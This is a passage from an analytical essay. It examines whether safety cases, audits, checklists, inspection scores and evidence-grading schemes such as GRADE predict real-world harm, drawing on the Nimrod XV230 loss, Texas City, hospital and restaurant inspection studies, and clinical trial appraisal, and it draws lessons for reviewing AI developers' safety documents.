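On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew got a fire warning eleven minutes later and turned towards Kandahar. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the crash. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a compartment containing the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air. The duct dated from about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had made the danger worse.

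The Nimrod had a safety case, which took four years and cost £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, records that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. (H73 was in both groups, so the two percentages overlap and don't add up to 70%.)

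At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

Whether a count would have helped depends on what was counted. A reviewer checking that each hazard had an entry would have given credit for H73, while one counting open hazards would have found that 40% of a supposedly complete safety case was unfinished. That figure is alarming even to someone who doesn't understand fuel systems, and an honest tally at the handover might have been enough to stop the sign-off. But once the ministry's team had given H73 a rating, it would have dropped out of the count of open hazards, although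 the aircraft was just as dangerous as before.

Finding out that the rating was wrong required checking the safety case against the aircraft. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, lists several of the errors:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
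| The cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

The last error is very large. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, a leak every fortnight at the estimated rate would require 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 Nimrods in the air around the clock. If it was for each coupling, the gap would be smaller. A coverage count could still give credit for every entry in the left-hand column, and would probably give the most for the fire suppression system, which did not exist.

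Aircrew could have corrected the mistake about the duct straight away. In the 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

H73 was on the list, but the list was incomplete. *MASSC Issue 3* points out that the safety case never identified the most likely route for the fuel, which was out through a valve during refuelling, back along the outside of the fuselage and in again through the joints. Crews had seen fuel do this before. The failure was therefore partly a gap in coverage, even though a careful assessment of H73 should have found this route by asking how fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

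Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, a case of confirmation bias. He was sure that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, a well-supported judgment, though one made in hindsight. He also found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, including impenetrable length, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that checked process but ignored substance. Most aircraft with such safety cases did not explode, so these faults can contribute to an accident but are not much use for predicting which aircraft will have one.

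He called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he thought they should be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

### Texas City and the audits before it

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The company then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker.

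The panel criticized BP's audits of process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. *The process safety audit*, by Allford, quotes its finding that the audits concentrated on compliance and on "verifying that required management systems were in place". BP did not appear to have used them to check whether those systems worked. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reached almost the same conclusion about Buncefield, an English fuel depot that caught fire later in 2005. Auditors there had established that a system existed, but not whether it was any good or whether anyone used it.

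BP also relied on the wrong measure of safety. Izundu reports the panel's finding that BP took its improving personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Most personal injuries are things like falls and cuts, which happen often enough to count. A company can get much better at preventing them without getting any better at preventing explosions. Using small, frequent AI incidents to judge the risk of catastrophes could lead to the same mistake.

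However, audits and investigations had raised serious concerns about the refinery in the years before the explosion, according to SHP Online, a health and safety magazine. A heading in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report lists "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005. The board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP's executives and directors either never received the audits and risk information or failed to respond to them, according to Claims Journal (2007).

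Many of the audits at BP checked the wrong thing, and the company did not act on the warnings it had. Gyenes describes one accident of each kind elsewhere. In one, studies had given management findings that could have served as early warnings, but nobody followed them up. In the other, at a chemical plant, internal and external audits both missed flaws in how the plant identified its hazards. A researcher who counted every accident after an audit as a failure of auditing would wrongly include cases where the audit correctly predicted the accident but nobody acted on the warning.

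A more basic weakness of these accounts is that they start from accidents. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plants have audits that check only paperwork, and ten plants blow up, nine of which had paperwork audits. An investigator who looked only at the accidents would see the same fault nearly every time. But the accident rate is 1% in both groups, nine of 900 and one of 100, so in this example the type of audit predicts nothing. The evidence from BP is not obviously more helpful. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that the Baker Panel found "material deficiencies" at all five of BP's US refineries, and only one had suffered this disaster.

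Studies that follow many sites, with and without accidents, would provide better evidence, but there are few of them for process safety. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, observe that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how well safety audits perform. They also ask what investigators mean when they complain of poor audit quality, which is a fair question because almost any audit looks poor after an accident.

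### Hospital accreditation and deaths

Hospitals are easier to study because there are many of them and many patients die in them. Most American hospitals pay a private body, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them against a long list of standards. Hospitals that pass are accredited, which allows them to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Hospitals without accreditation can qualify by passing a state agency's inspection.

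Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US general hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. They looked at more than four million Medicare patients who had one of 15 common medical conditions or one of six common types of surgery, and adjusted for differences among patients and among hospitals.

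| Outcome | Accredited | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, and their patients were slightly less happy. The difference in medical deaths, about four per thousand patients, did not meet the study's standard for significance. It may still be real, and it would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. An observational study can't show that it did, since hospitals choose which inspection to have.

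The study shows that passing the more elaborate and expensive inspection is a poor guide to whether a hospital's patients are more likely to survive. Part of the reason may be that accreditation comes down to a pass, and a pass that three-quarters of hospitals hold can't separate the excellent ones from the mediocre. The study doesn't show that inspection is useless, because both groups of hospitals were inspected.

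Hospitals may also behave differently while inspectors are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined surprise visits by the Joint Commission to 1,984 hospitals. Among Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The effect is small, but staff seem to have done something better that week and then stopped. If so, the inspectors assessed the hospitals when they were slightly safer than usual.

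### The surgical checklist

The most famous checklist in medicine, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and which operation they are having, and checks that they have had any antibiotics they need.

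For *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues collected data on 3,733 operations at eight hospitals in eight countries, introduced a surgical checklist, and then collected data on 3,955 more operations. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

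These are surprisingly large effects for a one-page checklist, but the study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the same months would also count in the checklist's favour. The death rate roughly halved at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%, but fell only from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer countries, a drop that could have been due to chance.

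Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after their introduction at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

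The data are compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. That rules out a fall of nearly half, like the one Haynes and colleagues found, but not a worthwhile benefit, so people who sometimes read this result as proof that the checklist doesn't work are overstating it. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths in the roughly 106,000 operations after the change.

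*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports more favourable results from a trial that randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the hospitals weren't all doing the same thing. Haynes and colleagues worked with local teams who trained the staff. Ontario hospitals had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in more than 90% of operations. Such figures can greatly overstate how fully teams carry out the checklist. In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital that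 had recorded 100% compliance with the part of the checklist done before the first cut. On average, the teams carried out four of the 13 items in that part.

### Prompting an action and scoring a document

A checklist that prompts action works by changing what people do next. If the nurse asks whether the patient has had antibiotics and the answer is no, somebody can give them before the operation starts. The list only needs to include a few important things that busy people forget, because the team can rely on its training and judgment for the rest.

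A scoring checklist, such as a coverage count, is applied after the work is done. Its total indicates how safe something is only if the list includes what matters, the document is true and the weights are roughly right. The success of the surgical checklist is therefore some evidence for giving the people who write system cards a short list of things to do before release, such as testing a version of the model with its refusals removed. It isn't evidence that counting items in a system card measures risk.

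A hospital that reports its checklist completion rate is using the checklist for both purposes. Completion can also predict survival. In *Effects of the introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on in-hospital mortality*, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) studied 25,513 patients at a Dutch hospital. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 56% lower for patients whose checklist was complete, but no lower for those whose checklist was only partly complete.

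Filling in the last few boxes may not have saved all those lives. Teams have less time for forms in an emergency, and emergency patients are more likely to die. The study adjusted for urgency and other differences, but probably not perfectly. Another possible explanation is that attentive teams complete the checklist and also do everything else well. In that case, the completion score would be a useful sign of a good team, but it would stop being one if the hospital started rewarding staff for full forms.

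### Inspection scores that did predict harm

Restaurant inspections are close to a pure coverage count. An inspector goes through a fixed list and subtracts points from a score of 100 for each violation.

*Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 restaurants around Seattle that had caused outbreaks with 56 that had not. It used each restaurant's last routine inspection before the outbreak, so the inspectors could not have known an outbreak would follow. The outbreak restaurants averaged 83.8 and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak. Restaurants that had broken the rules on keeping risky food at a safe temperature were about ten times as likely.

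This is a real success for counting, on a sample that includes places where nothing went wrong. Even so, a low score would say little about any one restaurant. Suppose one restaurant in 1,000 has an outbreak each year, a fifth of restaurants score poorly, and those are five times as likely to have one. If $r$ is the yearly risk for a restaurant with a good score, then

$$0.2 \times 5r + 0.8 \times r = 0.001,$$

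so $r$ is about 0.06%, and the risk for a restaurant with a poor score is about 0.28%. More than 99% of the poor scorers would get through the year without an outbreak. The score would be a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors first, and a bad way to decide which restaurants are dangerous.

Later studies elsewhere did not find the same result. *An assessment of the ability of routine restaurant inspections to predict food-borne outbreaks in Miami-Dade County, Florida* (Cruz, Katz and Suarez, 2001) compared 51 restaurants that had outbreaks with 76 others and found no difference in their overall inspection results. Only one serious violation, signs of vermin, was more common in the outbreak restaurants. *Restaurant inspection scores and foodborne disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had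 scored no worse than the rest.

The Tennessee data suggest two reasons. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score could depend heavily on which inspector visited. None of the 12 violations inspectors cited most often was a critical food safety hazard, so a restaurant's total could change without much change in the risk of food poisoning. In Seattle and Miami, a single item close to the cause of illness predicted outbreaks better than the total.

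Restaurant inspectors also have an advantage over anyone scoring an AI company's safety framework, because they can put a thermometer in the food.

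## What has medicine learned from rating the quality of evidence?

People who review clinical trials, like most outsiders judging an AI system, usually have only a written report and must decide how far to believe it. They usually do this for a systematic review, which gathers all the trials of a treatment and often pools their results into one estimate, a calculation called a meta-analysis. If the trials share a bias, pooling them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

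Medical researchers first rated a trial's quality by counting its good features. When the totals proved misleading, many switched to structured judgement, and a few then tested whether the judgements were any better.

### Adding up points

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. Doctors who know which treatment comes next may undermine this by steering sicker patients away from it. *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials* (Jüni, Altman and Egger, 2001) mentions that staff may hold a sealed envelope up to a bright light to read the next assignment. Allocation concealment means preventing staff from learning the next assignment in advance. Blinding means keeping patients, staff or the people who measure the results from knowing who received which treatment. Dropouts are also a problem, because patients who leave a trial often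 differ from those who stay.

A quality scale awards points for avoiding such problems. The popular Jadad scale gives up to two points for randomisation, two for blinding and one for accounting for dropouts. Reviewers often treat a trial with three points as good. In *Early nurse-initiated enteral nutrition and its impact on postoperative recovery*, reviewers scored 30 trials on this scale. Twenty-two reached three points, and nine of those got no points for blinding.

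*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) reports that by 1995 there were at least 25 scales and nine checklists for rating studies, with between three and 57 items. Many items had little to do with bias, such as whether the researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed. Scales also tended to give points for reporting a precaution, whether or not the researchers had carried it out properly. The Jadad scale has this weakness and also leaves out allocation concealment.

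Jüni and colleagues point out that a biased trial can therefore get full marks if its report is thorough. A well-run trial can also lose marks because its report leaves out details. Of the 122 antidepressant trials they mention, only one had a report that specified how the researchers randomised patients, though some of the others had presumably done it well.

### Twenty-five scales and seventeen trials

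Jüni and colleagues describe a 1999 test of how much the choice of scale matters. Researchers applied 25 scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of the anti-clotting drug heparin after surgery. They used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, then checked whether the newer form prevented more clots than the standard one.

| Number of scales | High-quality trials | Low-quality trials |
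|---|---|---|
| 6 | No clear advantage for the newer drug | Clear advantage |
| 7 | Clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

A reviewer who trusted only the high-quality trials could have concluded that the newer drug was better or that it wasn't, depending on the scale used to rate quality. The estimated reduction in clots in those trials ranged from 10% to 37%.

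Total scores had no significant association with the size of the benefit. The researchers also examined three features separately. Concealment and the handling of dropouts made no clear difference, but trials exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average when the people checking for clots knew which drug each patient had received. This is plausible because someone who expects the new drug to work may look less hard for a clot. But the evidence is thin, because the margin of error ran from 1% to 57% and testing three features carried roughly a one-in-seven chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The experiment gives much stronger grounds for distrusting total scores than for believing the 35% figure.

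A total score can fail to predict anything even when some of its items matter. An important item may have too little weight to change the total much, or two items may have opposite effects that cancel out.

Cancer researchers had similar trouble with scales. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* describes a review of head and neck cancer in which two comparisons came from trials rated high-quality on the three-item Jadad scale, while 14 did on a six-item version. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* reports that one group of reviewers stopped using its own total scores, partly because a score of six looks twice as good as a score of three but may not be.

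Looking at quality items one by one doesn't solve everything. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) examined 24 quality measures in 276 trials from four areas of medicine. None had a statistically significant association with the treatment effect overall. Seven associations were significant within single areas, but they did not consistently point the same way. If the study tested every measure in every area, chance alone would produce about five significant associations.

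Larger collections of trials have since shown that some flaws do inflate results. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reports this for poor randomisation and for failing to blind patients and outcome assessors. The average effects are modest. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) cites exaggerations of 11% for inadequate or unclear randomisation, 7% for inadequate or unclear concealment and 13% for a lack of double-blinding. In 2001 Jüni and colleagues had put the figure for concealment at 30%, so a scale weighted using the best evidence of the time would have given concealment far too many points.

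### Judging each source of bias separately

Between 2005 and 2007, Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, developed a tool with which reviewers judge each source of bias separately, without adding up the results. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) reports that 41 of 50 Cochrane groups recommended judging features separately, while the other nine recommended a scale. All 41 included concealment, but only two of the nine did.

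Higgins and colleagues prefer the phrase "risk of bias" to "quality" because a team can run a study as well as possible and still get a biased result. For instance, surgeons can't be blinded to which operation they are performing.

The current version of the tool, RoB 2, covers five sources of bias, which Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, set out:

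- the way the trial randomised patients
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing results
- the way the researchers measured the outcome
- selective choice of which result to report

For each source of bias, reviewers answer short, mostly factual questions, such as whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received which treatment. They can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Fixed rules turn the answers into a proposed rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", which the reviewers can override if they give reasons.

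The overall rating is normally the worst of the five ratings, though several ratings of "some concerns" can also add up to high risk. A trial with four flawless parts and one seriously flawed part is therefore rated at high risk of bias, whereas it might get most of the points on a scale.

Reviewers rate each result of a trial separately. Knowing which treatment they had may distort patients' reports of pain but can hardly change a count of deaths, so the same trial can get different ratings for those two results.

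Judgements of this kind are hard to make consistently. *Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which even experienced reviewers using RoB 2 had low agreement. ROBUST-RCT, their simpler replacement, has six core items. For each one, reviewers establish what happened in the trial, then judge whether it is likely to have biased the result. When inexperienced reviewers tried a draft, four of the first five got the same item wrong. Wang and colleagues dropped that item, and later testers assessed the core items correctly. The team had decided at the outset not to include items for detecting fraud, so reviewers still take the facts in the trial report on trust.

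### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the whole body of evidence about one outcome. Its developers created it in the 2000s, after reviewers appraised 106 earlier systems and concluded that none could reliably separate good evidence from bad. More than 110 professional organisations now endorse it, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues.

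Reviewers begin with the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning treatments, starts at low. The reviewers then lower the grade by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, in any of five areas:

- risk of bias in the individual studies
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree with one another
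- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question
- imprecision, when there is too little data
- publication bias, when researchers may have left unfavourable studies unpublished

Reviewers can raise the grade if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely remaining biases would have made it look smaller than it is. The final grade is high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the reviewers are very sure the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means they have almost no confidence in the estimate.

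*Habitual coffee consumption and risk of incident heart failure* follows these steps. Its studies had only observed coffee drinkers, so the evidence started with a rating of low. The reviewers could lower the rating further, for example if there were fewer than three studies, or raise it if coffee more than halved or more than doubled the risk.

Observational evidence starts with a low grade because it has misled doctors badly. Djulbegovic and colleagues recall that observational studies suggested hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, so millions of women were advised to take it. A high-quality trial then found the opposite. Under the coffee review's rules, an effect of that size would have been just too small to raise the grade.

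### Testing the grades

If GRADE works, new studies should rarely change a high-grade finding and often change a low-grade one. Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues tested this for a slightly modified American version of GRADE in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015). Since nobody knows a treatment's true effect, they checked whether each estimate stayed stable as more trials accumulated.

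The researchers took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight trials. To recreate the evidence available at earlier points, they kept only the earliest trials, such as the first four or six, which gave them 160 partial bodies of evidence. Two professional reviewers from a pool of 13 independently graded each one without seeing the full evidence. An estimate from the partial evidence counted as stable if the full evidence gave an effect of similar size with the same statistical significance.

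The reviewers' agreement was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect, even though all of them had been given written guidance and a practice exercise. Nearly half had used GRADE for five or fewer reviews, which may have lowered their agreement.

Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86% of findings with the top grade to stay stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. Only 17 of the 160 findings had that grade, so the shortfall is two or three findings. The experts had also expected no more than 33% of findings with the lowest grade to stay stable, but 54% did on the strictest definition.

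To measure how well the grades separated stable findings from unstable ones, Gartlehner and colleagues used the C index. It compares every possible pair of one stable and one unstable finding. A pair is concordant if the stable finding has the higher grade, and tied if both have the same grade. Then

$$C = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

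Suppose three stable findings are graded high, moderate and low, and two unstable ones are graded moderate and low. Pairing each stable finding with each unstable one gives six pairs, of which three are concordant, two are tied and one is the wrong way round. Each tie counts as half, so $C$ is $(3 + 1)/6$, or about 0.67. A perfect system would score 1, and random grading would average 0.5.

GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58. Someone guessing which of two findings would hold up would do barely better than chance by always picking the one with the higher grade.

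Gartlehner and colleagues thought many of the low grades were too strict. For two of the three definitions, they could make expectations fit the results fairly well by choosing percentages afterwards that were close to those they had observed. Adjusting the percentages changes how readers should interpret each grade, but it doesn't improve how well the grades distinguish between findings. In *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues still call GRADE suitable for conveying uncertainty, which seems generous. Two of the researchers belonged to the group that develops GRADE, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

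The study's design may have exaggerated how strict the low grades were. All 50 bodies of evidence ended up with a high grade, so the sample left out questions where the evidence stayed poor or confused. The full evidence also included the early trials, so the early and final results were bound to agree to some extent.

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) reports a test on 150 Cochrane reviews that their authors later updated with new data. It gives a better result for the top grade:

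| Original grade | Number of reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

High-grade findings held up well, but the three lower grades were hard to tell apart, and findings graded "very low" held up about as well as those graded "moderate". The C index for these figures is about 0.60, only slightly higher than in the 2015 study. Four-fifths of the reviews had one of the three lower grades, so the reliability of the top grade doesn't help much overall.

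A simple count of the problems reviewers identified put the findings in a more sensible order. Of the findings with no problems, 93% held up, compared with 75% of those with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The differences among the last three could easily be due to chance, and reviewers still had to judge what counted as a problem. But combining the problems into a grade does not seem to have added anything.

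In Djulbegovic and colleagues' 2022 study, estimates changed by about the same amount on average whether the evidence had moved up to the higher grades or down to the lower ones. They suspect this is because GRADE adds its concerns together even when some would inflate an effect and others would shrink it, a problem the old scales also had. However, the evidence moved down in only 16 of their comparisons, so they could have missed a large difference.

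### What AI reviewers could borrow

The heparin trials are a good reason not to use a total score to decide which AI safety documents to believe, because the choice of scale changed the conclusion about the drug. The weights in a score can also change a company's place in a ranking, as they do with SaferAI's framework scores.

The two steps in ROBUST-RCT would also be useful for judging AI safety cases, because how much a flaw matters depends on the claim. Suppose a developer tested only a version of its model trained to refuse dangerous requests. This flaw would seriously weaken a claim about what the model can do, but would hardly affect a claim about whether thieves could steal it.

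Cochrane's practice of using the worst rating as the overall rating also suits claims that a safety case depends on. If Birch, the imaginary developer with the biological weapons trial, ran the trial very well but used a weaker model than attackers could get, the overall rating should be the one given to the choice of model, not an average of all the ratings.

Reviewers who question a developer could also follow the advice of Higgins and colleagues to ask open-ended questions. They base this advice on a survey of 104 trial researchers. When asked directly, 43% said that the data analysts in their double-blind trials had been blinded, but only 3% of the published articles reported it. For a reviewer, "Which versions of the model did you test?" is therefore safer than "Did you test a version without refusals?"

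GRADE would fit some AI evidence quite well. A randomised trial comparing novices with and without access to a model would start with a high rating and perhaps lose a level for indirectness, because laboratory exercises are not a real attack. Most AI evidence has no such starting rating. Nobody has established how much trust a benchmark score deserves compared with a week of expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour.

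Medical researchers could estimate how much blinding matters because they had hundreds of trials, including blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments. A similar comparison would be very hard for AI safety documents because they mostly concern different models and different claims. But AI developers, unlike medical researchers, can run the same test on the same subject with and without a flaw. The outsiders who repeated Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods learned how much the original methods had mattered for that model without having to compare hundreds of models.

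Medical researchers can also check their grades against later results, because heparin is still the same drug ten years on. An AI model may be obsolete within months, but a quicker version of the 2015 experiment might still work. Reviewers could grade a developer's conclusion using only the first week of test results, then see whether the remaining results changed it. This would show whether the conclusion was stable, which doesn't guarantee that it was correct.

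## Can reviewers tell a strong argument from a weak one, and when is a simple tally better?

Medical reviewers using GRADE agreed only moderately with one another. Safety engineers have reviewed arguments for decades, but they have much less evidence about how well they do it. The little they have suggests that two competent reviewers of the same safety case will often find different faults.

### Two reviewers, different faults

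Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. Two of them independently read each case and marked every passage they thought was fallacious. They then met to decide which of their complaints were sound.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
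| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers ended up with 45 fallacies, but only eight had been spotted by both. In the first case, all four shared findings were of one type, mostly a single bad inference that appeared repeatedly in the document. Excluding that type, reviewer A found ten fallacies and reviewer B found three, with no overlap.

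Some of the faults look important. In the first case, one claim was that there was enough evidence to show the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of its four premises established only that someone had specified some part of the training, but a coverage count could have given credit for all three. In the airspace case, both reviewers caught an argument that the whole airspace was safe because each region was. The argument left out what might happen when one controller hands an aircraft over to another.

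Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more faults, not to measure agreement, and Reviewer A had more training in logic than the other. The reviewers looked only at the reasoning, so nobody knows whether the cases with more fallacies were for more dangerous systems. Still, they could agree afterwards on which complaints were sound, and they dropped one about the waste store. Recognising a fault that someone else has pointed out seems much easier than finding it.

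The researchers then drew up a list of 33 common fallacies for reviewers to check against. One is arguing from ignorance, such as claiming there are no other hazards because nobody has seen evidence of any. They planned trials in which students and engineers would review arguments containing deliberate flaws, with and without the list. Using deliberate flaws is the right way to test reviewers, because the researchers would know which arguments were bad.

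### How far reviewers agree

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured agreement directly. They used about 170 objections that an AI model had raised to two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each objection from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, where it was in the argument and why it mattered.

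Rohlinger and colleagues compared the scores using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the experts agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each expert used each score. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Part of the objection | Cruise control | Collider |
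|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In the cruise control case, the two experts gave 42 of 75 objections (56%) the same score on why the flaw mattered. Chance would have produced 57% agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when raters give most items the same score, as both experts did here, but 56% is poor on a three-point scale anyway.

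The experts agreed most about where the flaw was, the most factual of the three questions. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) similarly reports that two AI models judging answers to research questions agreed most on the most concrete criterion and least on the most holistic one.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to reproduce the experts' scores, which it did fairly well. This could make scoring more consistent, but the program learned from objections the experts agreed on, so at best it reproduces their shared opinion, which could be wrong.

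People also rate the same argument differently when they see it again. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, asked master's students to rate how well small arguments supported their conclusions, then had them repeat ten of their 50 ratings. The second rating typically differed from the first by 0.6 to 0.9 of a step on a four-step scale from "acceptable" to "rejectable". Only 24 questionnaires were usable, and experienced engineers might be more consistent.

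Scientific peer review is probably the closest thing to depth review that researchers have studied at scale. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which the average kappa between journal reviewers was 0.17. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) also found poor agreement at the journal *PLOS ONE*, which tells reviewers to judge accuracy alone, so differing tastes about which findings are important probably don't fully explain the disagreement.

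Experts may also disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Much of the disagreement was systematic because the experts followed different clinical approaches. Reviewers of AI safety cases could easily have the same problem if one thinks scheming is likely and another thinks it far-fetched. Averaging their ratings wouldn't show who was right.

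### Do safety cases make systems safer?

No outcome data exist to settle this question. No published study appears to show that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than comparable systems without them, or that better-argued safety cases are associated with fewer accidents.

NASA commissioned two reports from Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The first, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), described twelve uses of assurance cases and reviewed methods for evaluating them. The second was *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, list seven claims from the second report, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and make it clearer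 who is responsible for what. But the 2017 report's evidence came entirely from existing literature and interviews. People who write safety cases for a living tend to think well of them, and they may be right, but their opinion is weak evidence that the cases prevent accidents.

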